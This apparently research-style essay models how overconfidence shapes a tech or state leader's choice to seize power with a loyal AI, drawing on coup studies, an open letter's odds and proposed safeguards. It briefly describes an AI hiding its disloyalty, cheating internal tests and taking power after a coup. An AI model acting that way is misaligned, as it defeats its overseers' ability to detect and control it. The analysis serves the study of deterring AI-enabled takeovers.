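*The Evolution of Overconfidence* (Johnson, 2009) presents a model in which overconfident individuals do better than accurate ones if the resource they compete for is worth enough compared with what they lose by competing. Overconfident individuals start some losing fights, but they also claim prizes that nobody else contests, while those who underrate their strength give up prizes they could have won. Evolution can therefore favour overconfidence over many contests. But a state would certainly contest a seizure of power, and a leader who lost would be unlikely to get another contest in which to make up the loss.

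Confidence might also improve the true odds. In his book *Seizing Power*, Naunihal Singh argues that soldiers in a coup mostly want to avoid bloodshed and end up on the winning side, so they support whoever they expect to win. Davidson told AXRP that he finds this persuasive. Leaders who are certain of success may be better at creating the expectation that they will win. But at *S* = 30, confidence would have to triple the true probability, from 10% to 30%, to make the attempt a fair bet.

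### Errors about the other outcomes

A founder who overestimates an illegal plan's chances may also overestimate the company's. Suppose not trying is worth 60 to the leader if the company comes to dominate its industry and 15 if a rival overtakes it. If the company has a one-in-three chance of dominating, *S* is 30. A confident leader who puts the chance at two in three gets *S* = 45, which raises the break-even probability to 45%. The overestimate of the company then offsets the overestimate of the plan, and the attempt that seemed to have a 40% chance no longer looks worthwhile.

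This protection could disappear quickly. If the rival overtakes the company, *S* falls to 15, and an attempt that the leader still gives a 40% chance of success looks very attractive. A confident leader may therefore be most dangerous just after a business disappointment.

Leaders can also overestimate the value of success. William Walker was president of Nicaragua for less than a year before losing power, and anyone who took over a modern state might spend their whole rule defending it. If control is worth 50 rather than 100, a leader with *S* = 30 needs a 60% chance of success to break even.

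Underestimating how bad failure would be makes an attempt look better. If a leader thinks that half of all failures would go unnoticed and leave life as it was, failure looks worth 15 instead of 0, and the break-even probability drops from 30% to 18%. In the interview with AXRP, Davidson suggested that company heads would run a greater risk of detection than heads of state. A company head would have to keep the AI's loyalty secret, even from the company's own employees, while a president can build up power openly and claim the authority to do so.

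Harsher punishment raises the break-even probability. If failure is worth −50, a leader with *S* = 30 needs a 53% chance of success to break even. But overconfidence weakens the deterrent, because the punishment applies only if the attempt fails. At the true probability of 10%, each extra point of punishment takes 0.9 points off the attempt's expected value. A leader who believes the chance is 40% expects it to take off only 0.6.

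### How sure the leader is of the AI

In Filan's gamble, a leader is 95% sure that the AI will stay loyal. Suppose the leader values a takeover by a disloyal AI at −1,000, ten times as bad as personal control is good, because it might kill everyone. If the AI stays loyal, *V*, *F* and *S* are 100, 0 and 30 as before. The table shows the minimum chance of success, assuming a loyal AI, that the leader would need before making an attempt.

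| | Leader puts the risk of disloyalty at 5% | Leader puts it at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| The whole risk comes from the attempt | 84% | 35% |
| The risk exists anyway, and an attempt raises it by a fifth | 41% | 31% |
| The risk exists anyway, and an attempt adds nothing | 30% | 30% |

The top row shows why Filan thought the gamble so poor. A leader who believes the attempt has a 40% chance of success would refuse it at a 5% risk of disloyalty but accept it at 0.5%. Davidson replied that a company releasing a powerful system has already accepted this risk. In the bottom row, the risk is therefore the same with or without the attempt and doesn't affect the comparison.

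Davidson and Filan ended up somewhere between these positions. Davidson had not previously considered that someone planning a coup would want to spread the company's AI faster than competitors spread theirs. Filan accepted that a company already deploying its AI widely might need to deploy only 20% more, which would probably not decide the matter. If the risk rises in proportion, the middle row applies, and the extra danger is barely enough to deter a leader who believes there is a 40% chance of success and a 5% risk of a disloyal AI. The result also depends on the leader caring what happens to other people. A leader who thinks a disloyal AI is no worse than prison would need only a 32% chance of success to go ahead, even if the attempt caused the whole 5% risk.

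Leaders might have some reason to trust their AI. Davidson pointed out that the company could study the AI throughout training and could have internal tests too sophisticated for it to cheat. But Forethought notes that people are less likely to use an AI system in a coup if it is obviously disloyal. A system that hides its disloyalty well would not deter them, and it might take power for itself after the coup succeeded. So the leaders who go ahead will tend to include those whose AI looked more loyal than it was.

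### An open letter's numbers

*Letter to Heads of AI labs*, an open letter from October 2025, tries to persuade Musk, Altman, Amodei, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and its other recipients to shut down their companies. The writer estimates the odds a lab head might face by 2030, but calls the estimates "non-robust guesswork" and urges readers to substitute their own.

The letter gives a 25% chance that someone builds artificial superintelligence by then. If someone does, it gives a 30% chance of human extinction, a 40% chance that the winner of the race becomes permanent world dictator, and a 30% chance of something unforeseen. It puts the recipient's chance of being that winner at one in three. Multiplying these gives the recipient a 3.3% chance of becoming dictator (0.25 × 0.4 × 0.33), compared with 6.7% for living under somebody else's dictatorship and 7.5% for extinction. The writer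 concludes that this is a bad deal.

These odds are for staying in the race, which is legal, so they don't give the chance that a deliberate seizure of power would succeed. The comparison also leaves out how much the recipient values each outcome. A person who wanted to rule the world three times as much as they feared extinction might accept a 7.5% chance of extinction for a 3.3% chance of ruling. In a reply posted with the letter, someone asks how quitting would make extinction less likely. If other companies carried on, most of the 7.5% risk would remain, and only the part that quitting would remove should count against staying.

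The conclusion also depends heavily on the recipient's confidence. The small-business owners whom Cooper and colleagues surveyed put their chances of success at 8.1 in 10 on average. A lab head who was that sure of winning the race would have an 8.1% chance of becoming dictator and a 1.9% chance of living under another one. Carrying on would then be the better choice by both of the letter's comparisons, even though the recipient had accepted every other number in it. Several lab heads could reason this way at once, although at most one of them could win.

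This overconfidence could also weaken support for safeguards. Forethought argues that even very powerful people have good reason to want strong protections against coups if they imagine not knowing who would benefit from one. By the letter's numbers, a lab head is twice as likely to live under someone else's dictatorship as to run one, so rules that stop everyone from seizing power would be attractive. They would appeal much less to a lab head who feels sure of winning.

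### Why waiting looks pointless

Overprecision can leave the expected value of a now-or-never choice unchanged. Suppose the leader's 40% is an average of two equally likely possibilities. If the AI performs against real opposition as well as it did in tests, the attempt has a 70% chance, and if it doesn't, the chance is 10%. The attempt is worth ½ × 70 + ½ × 10 = 40, exactly as it would be if the leader were certain of 40%. (Being too sure about something that success depends on, such as the number of units a product will sell, can change the estimated chance itself.)

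The difference appears when the leader can wait and find out how well the AI performs. A leader with *S* = 30 would go ahead after learning that the chance is 70%, but would drop the plan and keep the 30 after learning that it is 10%. Waiting is therefore worth ½ × 70 + ½ × 30 = 50, 10 more than acting at once, and it remains the better choice unless the opportunity is more likely than not to disappear in the meantime. A leader who is certain that the chance is 40% expects to learn nothing by waiting, so even a slight risk of losing the opportunity is a reason to act now. If the chance is really 10%, that leader acts before getting the information that would have prevented the attempt.

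Gervais, Heaton and Odean (2002), in *The Positive Role of Overconfidence and Optimism in Investment Policy*, give the example of a company with 50 cents to spend on a project that is equally likely to return a dollar or nothing. The manager can wait for a rough signal about the outcome, and then wait again to learn the outcome for certain, but the project may disappear during either wait. Suppose the signal is favourable, and such signals are right 75% of the time. A manager who cares only about the average result should then wait for certainty if the project has more than a 67% chance of still being available. A manager who overestimates the signal's accuracy at 90% will wait only if that chance is above 89%.

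In the same model, a manager who overestimates the project from the start may invest without waiting even for the rough signal. If losing the money also carries a personal penalty equivalent to 25 cents, this becomes possible once the manager believes the chance of success is above 60%. The 60% comes from the break-even formula, with *V* = 1, *F* = −0.25 and *S* = 0.5. Gervais and colleagues find that moderate overprecision can help shareholders by making cautious managers act sooner, while optimistic managers sometimes take on projects that lose money on average. They suggest restraining such managers by demanding a higher return from risky projects, but nobody can impose that requirement on a leader's secret plan.

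Real executives seem to behave similarly. *A Cognitive Perspective on Real Options Investment* reports that overconfident chief executives of American public companies invest less in keeping their options open, especially in uncertain markets. This finding covers both executives who expect too much and those who underrate the uncertainty, so it doesn't isolate overprecision. In a laboratory experiment on irreversible decisions, Kort (2013) found that participants were willing to wait longer when the risk was higher or the odds were less clear. A leader who wrongly thought the odds of seizing power were clear would therefore probably wait less.

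High confidence may also cut short the search for other explanations. *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making* (Hong, Son and Kim, 2026) cites research showing that very confident physicians make more diagnostic errors than less confident peers and spend less time considering rarer conditions. A leader who felt sure how armies and courts would respond might likewise spend little time considering other responses. However, waiting to gather more information improves a decision only if that information can change the leader's mind. The paper also describes an older study in which clinicians learned about one patient in stages, and their confidence rose much faster than their accuracy.

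### Telling leaders that it is a bad bet

Filan's argument and the open letter are both meant to show leaders that an attempt, or the race that might lead to one, isn't in their interest. Such arguments can deter only people who believe them. Suppose a leader thinks the chance of success is 40%, a sceptic gives the true figure of 10%, and the leader settles on a weighted average of the two. With *S* = 30, the leader will give up the plan if the sceptic's figure gets more than a third of the weight. With *S* = 20, the weight must be more than two thirds. With *S* = 1, the leader will go ahead even after fully accepting the sceptic's figure, and with *S* = 90, the leader wouldn't make the attempt even at 40%.

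People who overestimate their chances may give very little weight to a sceptic's arguments. Kappes and Sharot thought that founders know the odds for businesses like theirs but think those odds don't apply to them. The head of an AI company could likewise agree that seizures of power usually fail, then point to a technology that no earlier plotter had. The sceptic's arguments would still deter leaders who listen. The leaders who weren't deterred would be those who trusted their own estimates most, so any attempts they made would tend to be poorly judged.

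The argument that an attempt would fail also gives a purely selfish leader no reason to hold back once better AI has raised the true probability of success above the leader's break-even point. Accurate information could even encourage an attempt. A leader with *S* = 1 who believes the chance of success is 0.5% would hold back, but would go ahead after learning that it was 10%. Moral objections and fear of a disloyal AI would still matter to a leader who felt them, because they don't depend on the attempt being likely to fail.

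### What the error does to everyone else's risk

For society, the number of attempts matters as well as how each one turns out. For example, there might be 100 occasions on which a leader with *S* = 30 could try to seize power, with a true probability of success of 10% on 90 of them and 50% on the other 10. Leaders who judge correctly make 10 attempts, of which 5 succeed on average. If they all overestimate by 30 points, they make 100 attempts, of which 14 succeed and 86 fail on average. The success rate drops from 50% to 14%, but there are nearly three times as many successful seizures. When several leaders are in a position to act, random errors in their estimates have a similar effect even if they don't overestimate on average.

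Failed attempts do harm too. People may die, a frightened government may keep its emergency powers, and other leaders may decide to act before somebody else does. If the attempt gave a disloyal AI more reach, arresting the leader might not take it away.

The example treats every occasion as separate, but a single leader may be choosing when to act. Suppose a leader has a 10% chance of success today and might later get an opportunity with a 50% chance. An overconfident leader tries now, probably fails and loses the company, while a well-calibrated leader waits. If there is a 40% chance that the better opportunity comes, the leader who waits has a 20% chance of taking power, twice that of the leader who tries now. Better calibration would then mean fewer attempts but more successful seizures.

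Which leader is worse for society depends on how much harm a failed attempt does. If a successful seizure does 100 units of harm and a failed attempt does *h*, the impatient leader causes 10 + 0.9*h* on average and the patient one causes 20 + 0.2*h*. The patient leader is worse when *h* is below about 14, or a seventh of the harm of a success. If a failed attempt also prompted governments to close off later opportunities, the patient leader would be worse still by comparison. Teaching AI company heads to forecast better is therefore an unreliable way to prevent seizures of power, unless the better opportunities are also closed off.

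### Safeguards that change both probabilities

Making success less likely doesn't always discourage people from trying. Rulers who fear a coup often set up other armed forces to counterbalance the regular army. De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, studied this practice across many countries and in 16 detailed cases. Coup attempts against these rulers were less likely to succeed, mainly because some soldiers had more reason to resist, but there were no fewer attempts. Creating a new force even raised the odds of an attempt in the following year. In a Hamilton College interview about a later book, De Bruin called this a real drawback of an otherwise effective strategy, and said the strategy can also weaken the army and encourage repression.

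Overconfidence among plotters could explain why the number of attempts didn't fall, but so could changes in the other values. Officers who expect a new force to take over their budget and status have less to lose by acting, so *S* falls. They may also see that their chances will be worse once the new force is ready, which gives them less reason to wait. Either effect could matter for the head of an AI company who learns that a strict new rule will take effect in a year.

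To deter an overconfident leader, a safeguard has to cut the true probability of success well below break-even. The leader in the earlier example mistakes a 10% chance (odds of 1 to 9) for a 40% chance (odds of 6 to 9), which multiplies the odds by six. If safeguards cut the true probability to 2% and the leader makes the same error, the leader will believe it is about 11%, which is low enough to deter anyone with *S* = 30. To keep such a leader's estimate below 30%, the true probability has to be below 6.7%. For a leader with *S* = 1, it has to be below 0.17%, which in practice means removing the opportunity.

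This works only if the leader knows about the safeguard and expects it to hold. A secret test for disloyal AI might stop an attempt but couldn't discourage one. A company rule that the leader can rewrite may do neither, and 80,000 Hours warns that powerful people might remove limits that become inconvenient. Forethought accepts that a leader could remove many of its proposed safeguards, but identifies two that no leader could remove alone: government oversight and technically enforced terms of service.

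Public facts that depend on people outside the leader's control are therefore the most likely to lower both probabilities. Forethought recommends that armed forces buy AI from several independent suppliers, and that no single person be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Davidson suggested on AXRP that one company's system could control a military robot while a competitor's system could shut it down. A leader might overrate their own AI and still see that it would not be enough, because the competitor would also have to cooperate. The leader could still be overconfident about winning the competitor over, but trying to do so would mean revealing the plan to someone with strong reason to report it.
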